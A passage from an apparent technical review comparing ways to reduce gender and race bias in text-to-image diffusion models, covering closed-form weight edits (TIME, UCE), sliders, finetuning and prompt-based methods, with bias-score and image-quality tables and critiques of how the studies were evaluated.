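In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices hold 2.2% of the denoising network's weights, and an edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

With a single edited vector c, the formula shows what happens to any other word vector d:

W′d = Wd + (v − Wc) × (c · d) ÷ (λ + c · c)

If c has length 1 and λ is 1, "doctor" moves halfway to "female doctor". A smaller λ moves it further. The edit also moves "teacher", which it wasn't meant to change, because the two words' vectors are similar. If their dot product is 0.8 and λ is 1, "teacher" moves in the same direction by 40% of the distance between "doctor" and "female doctor".

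A point halfway between the outputs does not guarantee that half the images show women, so Orgad and colleagues searched for a separate λ for each profession, using the share of women in validation images. They then tested 35 professions with other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing". The table gives the share of women for six of these professions.

| Profession | Original | Edited with its own λ | All edited at once, one λ |
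|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 72% | 54% | 67% |
| CEO | 4% | 35% | 33% |
| Teacher | 85% | 35% | 25% |
| Lawyer | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| Housekeeper | 99% | 56% | 83% |
| Farmer | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| Average bias score, all 35 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The edits for teachers and lawyers overcorrected. Editing all the professions together lost most of the benefit, because each edit also affected the other professions, especially those with the same stereotypical gender.

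The same experiment included random attribute sampling on the unedited model as an upper bound, which scored 0.14, half of TIME's score. Orgad and colleagues point out that a production system would need to adapt the sampling rule to different prompts. Their edit needed no such rule for "a pregnant doctor", which still produced only women after they debiased "physician". Prompts that named a gender mostly kept working. After edits toward men, "a female" plus the profession still produced 99.7% women, but after edits toward women, the success rate for "a male" plus the profession fell from 94% to 88.4%.

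### Protecting the neighbours

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. If E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to preserve, their method, UCE, minimises

sum over E of ‖W′c(i) − v(i)‖² + sum over P of ‖W′c(j) − Wc(j)‖²

and the solution is

W′ = (sum over E of v(i)c(i)ᵀ + sum over P of Wc(j)c(j)ᵀ) (sum over E of c(i)c(i)ᵀ + sum over P of c(j)c(j)ᵀ)⁻¹

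The last matrix has an inverse only if the listed vectors span the whole space, so UCE also preserves every coordinate direction. If it preserves only those directions, UCE reduces to TIME.

Preserving one concept can increase an edit's effect on another, as a two-coordinate example shows. Let "doctor" be (1, 0), "teacher" (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" (0.8, −0.6), and suppose the edit should raise one output by 1 for "doctor". If nothing is preserved, the smallest change adds (1, 0) to the relevant row of the matrix, which also raises the output by 0.8 for both "teacher" and "nurse". If the developer preserves "teacher", the change becomes (1, −1.33). The output still rises by 1 for "doctor" and does not change for "teacher", but it now rises by 1.6 for "nurse". Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which makes it easier to leave related concepts unchanged, but nothing specifically protects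 a concept missing from the list.

UCE also sets its targets differently. Instead of pointing "doctor" at "female doctor", it adds a multiple of each group word's vector:

v = W(c + α(1)a(1) + α(2)a(2) + …)

Here a(1) might be the vector for "male" and a(2) the one for "female". The program finds the multiples for each occupation in a loop:

1. Generate validation images for every occupation still on the edit list, and have CLIP count the groups.
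2. Move any occupation within 5 percentage points of its target to the preserve list.
3. For the others, set each α to η × (desired share − current share), where η controls the step size.
4. Compute new matrices and start again, until the edit list is empty.

As printed, the paper's algorithm reverses the subtraction in step 3, which works only if η is negative. The original model drew 6% women for "CEO", so the first round adds 0.44η of "female" and subtracts 0.44η of "male". An edit takes less than a minute, so the validation images probably account for much of the running time.

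### What UCE achieved in its own tests

Gandikota and colleagues tested 36 occupations with 250 images each. Their measure equals the gender bias score, and UCE lowered its average from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME scored 0.44 in the same test, or 0.31 with UCE's preservation term added. Results varied a great deal between occupations.

| Occupation | Original | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.06 |
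| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Physician | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Writer | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.40 |

A tolerance of 5 percentage points corresponds to a bias score of 0.10, and only 10 of the 36 occupations finished at or below that. Chance can't explain the larger misses, since a balanced model would average about 0.05 with 250 images. A likely reason is that the program stops generating validation images for an occupation once it is on the preserve list, so later edits can shift its balance unnoticed. Counselors were close enough to balance to go on that list immediately, yet ended up with a split of 70 to 30.

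For race, Gandikota and colleagues showed example images but no counts, because they considered classifiers too unreliable. They also warn that adding a group's vector to improve racial balance can skew gender balance. The unedited model generated 48% men for "a black person" but 96% men for "a native american person", so adding the second prompt's vector may also add men.

*MIST* (2024) criticises TIME and UCE for changing the outputs for every word vector in the edited prompt, which can affect surrounding concepts. MIST changes only the output for the marker that ends the prompt, on the hypothesis that this marker's vector carries the overall context.

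A model's architecture also limits whether UCE can be used. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works with any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections. Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 through SDXL meet that condition. In versions 3 and 3.5, the transformer changes the text vectors from block to block, so after the first block there is no fixed vector for "doctor" to put into the formula.

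UCE can produce unusable images even on a suitable architecture. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried it on SDXL and got grey, noisy images in some cases, so they dropped that combination from their study.

### A slider instead of a fixed edit

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, took a middle route between training and editing. They train a small LoRA on the denoising network for one attribute, using a pair of opposing prompts. For age, the adapter learns to turn the prediction for "person" into

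prediction for "person" + η × (prediction for "old person" − prediction for "young person")

A single pair of prompts can also capture unwanted differences, such as a change of race along with age. To average these out, the training repeats the comparison with race words added to both prompts. For attributes that are hard to put into words, pairs of pictures can replace the prompts.

During generation, the network uses W + αBA, where the user chooses α. A larger α makes the person look older, a negative one makes them look younger, and 0 restores the original model. The adapter stays off for the first steps to preserve the composition. On SDXL, the age slider changed age more strongly than Prompt-to-Prompt, an image-editing method, and altered the picture less. *FreeSliders* (2025) proposes a version that needs no training.

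A slider with a fixed α shifts every image in the same direction, so it can't balance demographics by itself. A program has to either alternate between positive and negative values of α, which is attribute sampling with an adjustable strength, or search for one value per occupation, as TIME does with λ.

### Requirements and signs of failure

All four methods need access to the weights. They differ in what the developer has to prepare and in what goes wrong.

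| Method | Needed in advance | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| *LightFair* | A list of occupations, group words, and generated images of every group for each occupation | Shares stay uneven although the distances are equal; stray objects appear if the new encoder starts too early |
| TIME | A source and a destination prompt for each occupation, and validation images to choose λ | The skew reverses, or similar occupations shift too |
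| UCE | Lists of occupations to edit and concepts to preserve, group words, and a classifier for the validation images | Balanced occupations drift, synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" diverge, or images turn grey and noisy |
| Concept Sliders | Opposing prompts or picture pairs, and words for the attributes to hold constant | Another attribute changes as the slider moves |

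## Comparing the bias scores

To compare prompting with finetuning, a study has to test both on the same model, with the same occupations and the same classifier. Only a few studies do this, and their results seem to conflict. Fu and colleagues treat one kind of prompting as an upper bound on performance, while *LightFair* reports that a closely related method left Stable Diffusion 1.5 more skewed than before. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers defined and ran prompting.

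### Finetuning against a fairness instruction

Shen and colleagues compared their finetuning method with four others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the 50 occupations excluded from training. One was Bansal and colleagues' fairness instruction, which the later papers call an ethical intervention. Another was Concept Algebra, which removes a gender direction from the network's noise predictions and leaves the weights unchanged.

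Each score in the table comes from the run that targeted that attribute. Perfectly balanced images would still score 0.10 for gender and 0.06 for race by chance, so the possible reduction is the original score minus that chance score.

| Method | What it changes | Gender bias score | Possible reduction achieved | Race bias score | Possible reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 0.67 | – | 0.42 | – |
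| Fairness instruction | Words of the prompt | 0.56 | 19% | 0.37 | 14% |
| debiasVL | Prompt vectors | 0.98 | None (worse) | 0.38 | 11% |
| Concept Algebra | Noise predictions | 0.47 | 35% | Not tested | – |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 0.59 | 14% | 0.40 | 6% |
| Finetuning | Text-encoder weights | 0.23 | 77% | 0.12 | 83% |

The race scores look small because their maximum is 0.50. The instruction's score of 0.37 is 74% of that maximum, compared with 24% for finetuning. For gender, where the maximum is 1, the split was about 78 to 22 with the instruction and about 62 to 38 with finetuning.

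The instruction and UCE have scores too close to rank. Their gender scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across occupations, so an average over 50 occupations is uncertain by about 0.05. Finetuning's lead is much larger than this uncertainty.

The instruction's effect barely depended on which attribute it addressed. Instructing the model to balance gender also lowered the race score to 0.37, and instructing it to balance race lowered the gender score to 0.58. The instruction seems to have made the images more varied in general. In contrast, when Shen and colleagues used UCE to balance gender and race together, the gender score rose to 0.72, above the original.

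Finetuning's lead narrowed on the 40 prompts taken from web captions.

| Method | Gender, captions | Race, captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| UCE | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Finetuning | 0.32 | 0.30 |

When both methods aimed to balance gender and race, finetuning beat the instruction on gender by 0.39 on the training template and by 0.19 on the captions. For race, finetuning beat UCE by only 0.06.

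Shen and colleagues didn't test attribute sampling. They mention Fair Diffusion, which steers each image toward a randomly chosen gender, but object that it cannot help with occupations that are not known in advance. That is a fair criticism of its lookup table, but it matters less in their main test, where every prompt ended in "a person" and a program could have put "female" or "male" before "person" without recognising the occupation.

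### The widest comparison

*LightFair* compares its method with 16 baselines, including the unmodified model. It tests 15 of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six occupations, 100 images per prompt and five repeats. The table lists the paper's fairness scores, ordered by gender bias. A perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.08 for gender and 0.07 for race by chance.

| Method | What it changes | Gender bias score | Race bias score | Gender Bias-Q |
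|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LightFair* | Text-encoder weights | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Finetuning by Shen and colleagues | Weights | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| ITI-GEN | Soft prompts, one per group | 0.39 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| MIST | Cross-attention weights | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| AITTI | A trained vector for each occupation | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| Balancing Act | Guidance from an added network | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
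| Fairness instruction | Words of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.37 | 2.63 |
| Fair Mapping | Prompt vectors, through an added network | 0.46 | 0.34 | 2.16 |
| SANER | CLIP's text features | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| Textual inversion | Trained pseudo-words | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| TIME | Cross-attention weights | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.76 |
| FairSM | Text guidance, switched during denoising | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.83 |
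| Original model | Nothing | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| DEAR | CLIP's image features | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| Fair Diffusion | Guidance toward a sampled group | 0.79 | 0.50 | 3.25 |

DEAR has exactly the same scores as the original model because it changes only CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use to generate pictures. Bias-Q, which measures the gap between groups in how well images match the prompt, is too noisy to rank the methods. Fair Diffusion's score of 3.25 has a reported spread of 1.15, and several other methods have spreads above 0.5.

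The gender bias scores of methods that change weights vary widely, from 0.30 to 0.78. The three methods that edit cross-attention weights scored 0.39, 0.65 and 0.78. Methods that don't change the weights cover almost the same range.

The first two rows are less comparable than they look. *LightFair*'s method was apparently not tested on any new occupations, while Shen and colleagues' method was built for a different template from *LightFair*'s "Photo portrait of a". The change of wording could explain much of the difference between the latter method's score of 0.38 here and its 0.23 in Shen and colleagues' own test, since it also performed worse on web captions.

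Thirty people also rated the fairness of images from five of these models on a scale from 1 to 5. The original model averaged 1.9, Shen and colleagues' finetuning 3.2, Balancing Act 3.5, Fair Mapping 3.8 and *LightFair* 4.3. The raters found Fair Mapping fairer than Shen and colleagues' finetuning, although Fair Mapping had a worse bias score. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16, where 1 is full agreement). The study included no method that changes the words of the prompt.

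On version 2.1, the fairness instruction came much closer to finetuning. It reduced the gender score from 0.85 to 0.42, while *LightFair* reduced it to 0.33, with a spread of 0.10. UCE raised the gender score to 0.90. The instruction reduced the race score from 0.63 to 0.55, and *LightFair* reduced it to 0.40.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports baseline bias scores for version 2.1 that match *LightFair*'s to the last digit, including the spreads, so they don't independently confirm those results. In the paper's own ablation, the original model scored 0.82 on gender instead of 0.85.

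The new result is for their own method, which adjusts the prompt's vectors during denoising and leaves the weights unchanged. It scored 0.26 for gender and 0.15 for race. The race score is well below the 0.40 of *LightFair*, which changes the weights, so a method can compete with *LightFair* without changing them.

### Attribute sampling on Stable Diffusion 3

Fu and colleagues did not test any finetuned models, but they ran both kinds of prompting on Stable Diffusion 3. For attribute sampling (FairPrompt), they used prompts that named each group equally often. For the fairness instruction (ForcePrompt), they added sentences such as "Please avoid gender bias." The table gives their fairness score, where higher is better. The last row is the average score a perfectly balanced model would get with 12 images per prompt.

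| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.292 | 0.266 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 |
| Attribute sampling | 0.732 | 0.444 |
| Perfect balance, random draws | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The original model had a gender bias score of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the instruction, 0.44 for FairImagen and 0.27 for attribute sampling. The scores for the two kinds of prompting differ by more than those of most methods in the table from *LightFair*.

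Fu and colleagues call attribute sampling an upper bound because someone designs the prompt for each image, which they consider too laborious for ordinary use. The labour is a weak objection, since a program can add the attributes to the prompts automatically. The result is also not a mathematical limit, because the fairness score is 1 if the program names women and men equally often and every image matches its prompt. A score of 0.732 means that the labels were, on average, about 1.6 images out of 12 away from an even split.

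Some of those errors may come from DeepFace, the open-source face-analysis package that Fu and colleagues used as their classifier. If DeepFace had the error rates in Teo and colleagues' example, it would measure an even split as 44% women, a gap of 0.12.

Race was much further from balance, even when the prompts named the groups. Some of the words in the prompts may have had no effect on the images, or DeepFace may have confused some of the five groups, as Shen and colleagues' classifiers did with similar groups.

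### Newer results on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that change a model's weights and methods that don't on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Their method, FairFlow, adds a trained direction for one group to the image features in a few transformer layers, without changing the weights. Weak Guidance adds a group's vector to the prompt's vectors. The only baseline that changes weights is BiasNeuron, which finds and updates the neurons most involved in the bias. Chen, Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores with the same formula and classifier as Fu and colleagues.

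| Method | Gender, SD 3 | Race, SD 3 | Gender, FLUX | Race, FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.244 | 0.464 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.486 | 0.254 |
| FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.224 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.600 | 0.489 |

Chen and colleagues generated only six images per prompt. If they scored each prompt separately, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.69 on gender, which would mean Fair Diffusion and FairFlow both came close to balance on Stable Diffusion 3. BiasNeuron barely changed the original model's scores on Stable Diffusion 3 but did better on FLUX, where its gender score was slightly above Fair Diffusion's.

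BiasNeuron poorly represents finetuning in general, because it locates particular neurons, whereas Shen and colleagues trained against the measured share of each group. The result still shows that changing the weights of a newer model can reduce bias less than steering each image toward a group.

### Why prompting succeeds in one paper and fails in another

The bias scores differ most between two kinds of prompt, fairness instructions and attribute sampling, which names the group in the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested only a fairness instruction. Fu and colleagues tested both, and attribute sampling scored far better. Calling both methods "prompting" makes the instruction's weak results look like evidence that naming the group doesn't work.

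That doesn't explain why Fair Diffusion, which does choose a gender for each image, scored 0.79 in *LightFair*. If it had steered half the images toward women and half toward men, a gap of 0.79 would mean that at least 79% of the images steered toward the gender that appeared less often showed the other one. But Friedrich and colleagues, who developed the method, found that it brought the median share of women close to half on the same version of Stable Diffusion.

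*LightFair* suggests that over-correction moved the bias from one group to the other. This would happen if the program steered most images in the same direction, for example by turning male CEOs into women while the nurses remained women. Overly weak guidance is a less likely cause, because the images differed from the originals about as much as they did after Shen and colleagues' finetuning. The cause remains uncertain because *LightFair* describes the baseline only briefly, mentioning random additional text but not the probabilities or the guidance strength. The score of 0.79 is better evidence of a failed setup than of a limit on attribute sampling.

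Papers also use the name "Fair Diffusion" for different procedures. Fu and colleagues cite it as the basis for their attribute sampling, but they put the demographic group in the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe it as appending instructions, yet report that it added six seconds to generation. Extra words would add almost no time, so Chen and colleagues probably ran the additional noise predictions that guidance requires.

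Fair Diffusion relies on classifier-free guidance, which FLUX.1-dev doesn't use by default. This could explain Fair Diffusion's low gender score on FLUX, but not completely, because its race score was almost the same on both models.

Differences in prompt templates, occupations and classifiers have smaller effects on the scores. *LightFair* uses six occupations, including several with strong stereotypes, and failure on a single occupation can change the average by up to a sixth of the scale. Shen and colleagues used 50 occupations, and Fu and colleagues used 100. Race scores are especially hard to compare because the papers use different racial categories.

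### Baselines do worse in other people's tests

Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method, so the table compares the gender bias scores in each method's original paper with scores from later tests by other researchers. Fairness scores are converted to bias scores where necessary.

| Method | In its own paper | In later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.38 in *LightFair* |
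| UCE | 0.22 | 0.59 in Shen and colleagues; 0.78 in *LightFair* |
| TIME | 0.28 | 0.65 in *LightFair* |
| ITI-GEN | Close to 0 | 0.39 in *LightFair*; 0.73 in Fu and colleagues |
| FairImagen | 0.44 | 0.83 in Chen and colleagues |

Every method did worse in the later tests. Some of the decline is due to the later studies changing the occupations, the template or the model. For example, ITI-GEN originally used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one text encoder, but Fu and colleagues ran it on version 3, which has three.

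The difference in FairImagen's scores is harder to explain this way. Chen and colleagues followed its published evaluation setup and used the same model family, classifier and formula. They generated six images per prompt instead of twelve, which lowers the fairness score somewhat, but not enough to explain the drop from 0.56 to 0.173. Their score is close to the 0.167 that Fu and colleagues measured for the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues list separate steering strengths for FairFlow on each model and attribute, but no corresponding settings for the baselines.

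Fu and colleagues treated the methods more evenly, tuning each one on 20 development prompts and reporting results on 100 others. However, they chose the settings with the best average of fairness, prompt match and image quality, so a method's published fairness score may not be the highest it can reach.

*FairGen* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a clear example of a baseline that probably kept the wrong setting. The paper tests gender balance on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two targets, an even split and 20% men. It measures the straight-line distance between the target shares and the classifier's average probabilities. The last column gives the share of men that this distance implies for the 20% target.

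| Method | Distance from an even split | Distance from 20% men | Implied share of men, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.424 | 0.847 | 80% |
| UCE | 0.284 | 0.536 | 58% |
| Finetuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.387 | 47% |
| ITI-GEN | 0.093 | 0.472 | 53% |
| FairGen | 0.003 | 0.005 | 20% |

ITI-GEN did better than finetuning when the target was an even split, but worse when it was 20% men. In the second case, 53% of the people in ITI-GEN's images were men, which suggests that the researchers still used its male and female soft prompts equally often. They could have aimed for 20% by using the male prompt for every fifth image. The 20% comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether trained prompts or finetuning can better meet an unequal target.

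These figures also seem to pool all 100 occupations, so opposite skews in different occupations could cancel out. If the researchers had scored each occupation separately, random variation across its 100 images would give even a perfectly balanced model an average distance of about 0.06, far above FairGen's 0.003.

### Weights and prompts as predictors

FairGen changes the weights, but it works like attribute sampling. It trains a small adapter for each group on the cross-attention layers, and a program randomly picks an adapter for each image according to the target distribution. Fu and colleagues' group words, ITI-GEN's soft prompts and FairFlow's added directions use the same idea at three other points in the model.

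Whether a method assigns a demographic group to each image predicts its bias score better than whether it changes the model's weights. UCE changes the weights and the fairness instruction changes only the prompt, but neither assigns a group, and they scored similarly in Shen and colleagues' test (0.59 and 0.56). Assigning a group doesn't guarantee a low score, because the generated image may not match the assignment. ITI-GEN, for example, assigns groups but scored 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 3.

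Most of these methods leave the demographic group shown in each image to the random noise. Shen and colleagues' finetuning is the main exception. It uses the group shares in the model's own images to train it, which an instruction or a closed-form edit to the weights doesn't do by itself. Their ablation also gives the clearest test of where to intervene. With the same loss, a soft prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, balanced gender almost as well as changes to the text encoder.

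None of these studies compares rotating ordinary group words in the prompt from image to image with finetuning the same model toward a target distribution, so the closest evidence is indirect. In Orgad and colleagues' test, randomly sampled group words left half as much bias as TIME, but TIME is a closed-form edit, not finetuning. ITI-GEN beat finetuning in Jiang and colleagues' pooled results for an even split and tied with it in *LightFair*, but ITI-GEN uses trained vectors instead of words.

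The gap for group words, estimated from Seshadri and colleagues' caption test, is at most 0.03, well below the 0.16 for Shen and colleagues' best finetuned model. But these figures come from different prompts and classifiers, and nobody has measured the two methods together. A direct comparison would run both on Stable Diffusion 3.5 under the measurement protocol set out earlier.

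## Checking image quality, diversity and spillover

Two methods with equal bias scores can still differ in image quality, the variety of people within each demographic group, and side effects on other attributes. These differences matter when choosing between prompting and finetuning.

### Match with the prompt and the original picture

Shen and colleagues compared each method's images with the prompt (CLIP-T) and with the original model's images for the same prompt and noise (CLIP-I and DINO). The table covers their gender test. The last column is half the change in the bias score, which is the smallest share of images whose apparent gender had to change to produce that difference in score.

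| Method | Gender bias score | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO | Images that had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Fairness instruction | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 5.5% |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 4% |
| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 10% |
| debiasVL | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 15.5%, in the wrong direction |
| Finetuning | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 22% |

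Finetuning left the match with the prompt unchanged, while the fairness instruction lowered it slightly, by 0.02. *LightFair* found the same order with other occupations and another version of CLIP, scoring the original model 29.31, Shen and colleagues' finetuning 29.34 and the instruction 28.57 on a different scale. One likely reason for the lower score is that the instruction often makes Stable Diffusion draw several people, as Bansal and colleagues noticed, although the prompt describes one. The difference between finetuning and the instruction disappeared on the 40 prompts from web captions, where both scored 0.40, as did UCE, against 0.41 for the original model.

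The instruction does less well on the similarity scores. Even a perfect intervention would score below 1, but the instruction's improvement required a different gender in only about one image in 18. If those images had scored 0.60 and the others had stayed identical, CLIP-I would have been about 0.98. The actual score of 0.68 means the instruction changed most images considerably, usually without changing the person's gender. Finetuning changed the gender in at least four times as many images, yet its images stayed closer to the originals.

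A test that includes attribute sampling should calculate CLIP-T against the neutral prompt for every method. Scoring a picture of a woman against "a photo of a female doctor" would give attribute sampling an advantage unrelated to how well the picture shows a doctor.

### Automatic quality scores

*LightFair* also reports two scores from networks trained to judge images. The aesthetic score estimates how attractive people would find an image, and the artifact score estimates how many visible distortions it has, so lower is better. The table shows some of its gender results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

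| Method | Gender bias score | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | Aesthetic score | Artifact score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 29.31 | – | 4.78 | 2.65 | 275 |
| *LightFair* | 0.30 | 30.57 | 80.1 | 4.79 | 2.60 | 234 |
| Finetuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 29.34 | 76.2 | 4.38 | 2.86 | 278 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.39 | 28.36 | 68.8 | 4.36 | 2.86 | 247 |
| MIST | 0.39 | 29.10 | 76.7 | 4.69 | 2.64 | 254 |
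| AITTI | 0.41 | 29.03 | 77.3 | 4.61 | 2.69 | 267 |
| Balancing Act | 0.41 | 29.30 | 77.4 | 4.71 | 2.68 | 272 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.46 | 28.57 | 71.9 | 4.53 | 2.78 | 264 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 28.79 | 75.9 | 4.57 | 2.82 | 270 |

Shen and colleagues' finetuning lowered the aesthetic score by 0.40, several times the spread between repeats (0.06 to 0.08). The race version lowered it slightly more, to 4.33. The fairness instruction lowered the score by 0.25 when it addressed gender but hardly at all when it addressed race.

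An aesthetic score can itself be biased toward some demographic groups. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing images for two other quality scores made many of the Black people in them look white. But such a bias can't explain the whole loss, because *LightFair*'s own method produced more balanced images with no drop in the score. Those results come from the method's designers, who ran Shen and colleagues' model on a prompt template it wasn't trained for.

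### Why an FID of 275 says little

A good image generator can have an FID below 10 when its images are the same kind of picture as the reference photographs. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 275 in *LightFair* mainly because the reference photographs are FairFace's cropped face photographs, while the prompts are for portraits of doctors and taxi drivers, with clothes and a background. This mismatch raises the FID by much more than most of the gaps between methods.

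FID can be misleading, since images can evidently move closer to FairFace while looking worse. With debiasVL on version 2.1, FID improved from 259 to 245, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.12 to 3.53, the artifact score rose from 2.24 to 2.93, and the images matched their prompts less well. ITI-GEN shows a milder version of the same conflict on version 1.5.

The conclusion about a method can also depend on the reference photographs. *Debias Anything*, which takes most of its Stable Diffusion baselines from an earlier paper, uses FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, as its reference. Against FFHQ, the original version 1.5 scores 120 and Shen and colleagues' finetuned model scores 161, which is clearly worse. Against FairFace, the two models scored 275 and 278, a difference smaller than the spread between repeats.

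FID also depends on sample size. In *Debias Anything*, the same face generator at the same setting had an FID of 12.4 with 2,000 images and 6.4 with 5,000. *LightFair* generates 100 images for each of six occupations, far too few to estimate how the roughly 2,000 features used in FID vary together.

### The quality gap between women and men

In *LightFair*'s comparison, Bias-Q rose from 1.90 to 2.31 after Shen and colleagues' finetuning. The paper cites their method as one that balances how often each gender appears but makes image quality less equal between genders.

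The evidence for that is weak. The reported spreads over five repeats are 0.67 for the original model and 0.35 for the finetuned one. If these are standard deviations, the increase of 0.41 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Fair Diffusion's increase to 3.25 is about 2.3 times its standard error, but that baseline was probably set up badly. CLIP's own stereotypes could also widen the gap when a model generates more female CEOs and male nurses.

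### What viewers preferred

Human judgments of another kind of finetuning were more favorable. Esposito and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one from the version they had finetuned on balanced images captioned without group words. Viewers preferred the finetuned model's faces 64.1% of the time and found its images more photorealistic 55.1% of the time.

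The main text doesn't give the number of comparisons. If the judgments were independent, it would take about 50 to distinguish 64.1% from an even split and about 370 to distinguish 55.1%. The preference for the faces is therefore fairly convincing even if the test was small, but the advantage in photorealism may be due to chance.

The faces probably look better because SDXL, a newer and larger model, generated all the training images. Version 1.5 was therefore learning from a stronger model as well as from a more balanced set of people. SDXL finetuned on its own images would not have this advantage, and the preference test didn't include it. Shen and colleagues' model also lacked this advantage because it trained on its own output.

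Esposito and colleagues also tested prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Diversity finetuning lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, by only about 1%, from 0.2573 to 0.2543. However, CLIP can miss flaws in the images themselves.

### Defects on general prompts

Finetuned weights affect every request, including those unrelated to occupations. Shen and colleagues took 19 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts users wrote for Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, they generated six images with the original model and six with the model finetuned for gender and race, using the same noise for both.

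Most pairs looked very similar. The finetuned model could still draw a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa and a dinosaur in the streets of New York, and it still recognised the actress Elizabeth Olsen. But the researchers found three kinds of damage:

- One picture of the wrestler John Cena, in a costume of wires and metal, had an unnatural facial texture.
- Some cartoon illustrations became noisier, including one of the monster Cthulhu as a small child and one of Squidward from *SpongeBob SquarePants*.
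- The rapper Snoop Dogg looked less like himself.

The lead author made these judgments alone, and the paper warns that they may not generalize. The original model also produced some unnatural images. The Snoop Dogg prompt is a poor test of likeness because it misspells his name and describes him as a creature from the film *Alien*. Even so, training that changes faces to match group targets could plausibly weaken likenesses, and developers whose users request named people should test for this.

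Six images per prompt would miss many rarer defects. If a finetuned model spoiled one image in 20 for a particular prompt, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the six was spoiled. A stronger test would have raters compare several hundred pairs of images in random order, without knowing which model made which image.

Prompting avoids this risk, because a program can leave a prompt about a squirrel unchanged. The damage is then limited to prompts the program rewrites, including any it should have left alone.

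### Comparing methods at matched fairness

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they push the images toward the target. A stronger push usually improves balance but, beyond some point, makes the images worse. If a paper uses a gentle setting for method A and a strong one for method B, A's images may look better even if B would produce better images at the same level of balance.

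*Debias Anything* shows this trade-off. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers a whole batch of images during denoising. A small added network uses the denoising network's internal activity to predict how an image-text encoder (SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP) would represent the finished picture. The difference between the encoder's vectors for two sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", gives a direction. At each step, the method ranks the batch along that direction and pushes the half that looks more female toward "woman" and the rest toward "man". Shen and colleagues assign their training targets in a similar way.

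The table shows the results of increasing the guidance strength for eyeglasses in a small face generator. Few people in its images wore glasses at first, and the researchers wanted half to wear them. FID compares the generated images with real photographs in which half the people wear glasses.

| Guidance strength | Distance from an even split | Implied split | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.614 | 93 to 7 | 16.2 |
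| 100 | 0.441 | 81 to 19 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0.320 | 73 to 27 | 11.6 |
| 400 | 0.198 | 64 to 36 | 15.5 |
| 600 | 0.156 | 61 to 39 | 21.2 |

FID improved at first, largely because the share of people with glasses moved closer to that of the reference photographs. Past a strength of 200, the distortion outweighed this gain. The method's FID could therefore be better or clearly worse than the original model's, depending on the strength used.

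For a fair comparison with Balancing Act, they adjusted their own method's strength until both methods were about equally far from the target. Balancing Act also steers a batch during denoising, but it relies on a predictor trained with labelled attributes. The test used a generator of celebrity faces. Each table cell gives the distance from an even split, followed by FID.

| Attribute | Balancing Act | *Debias Anything* | With its diversity term |
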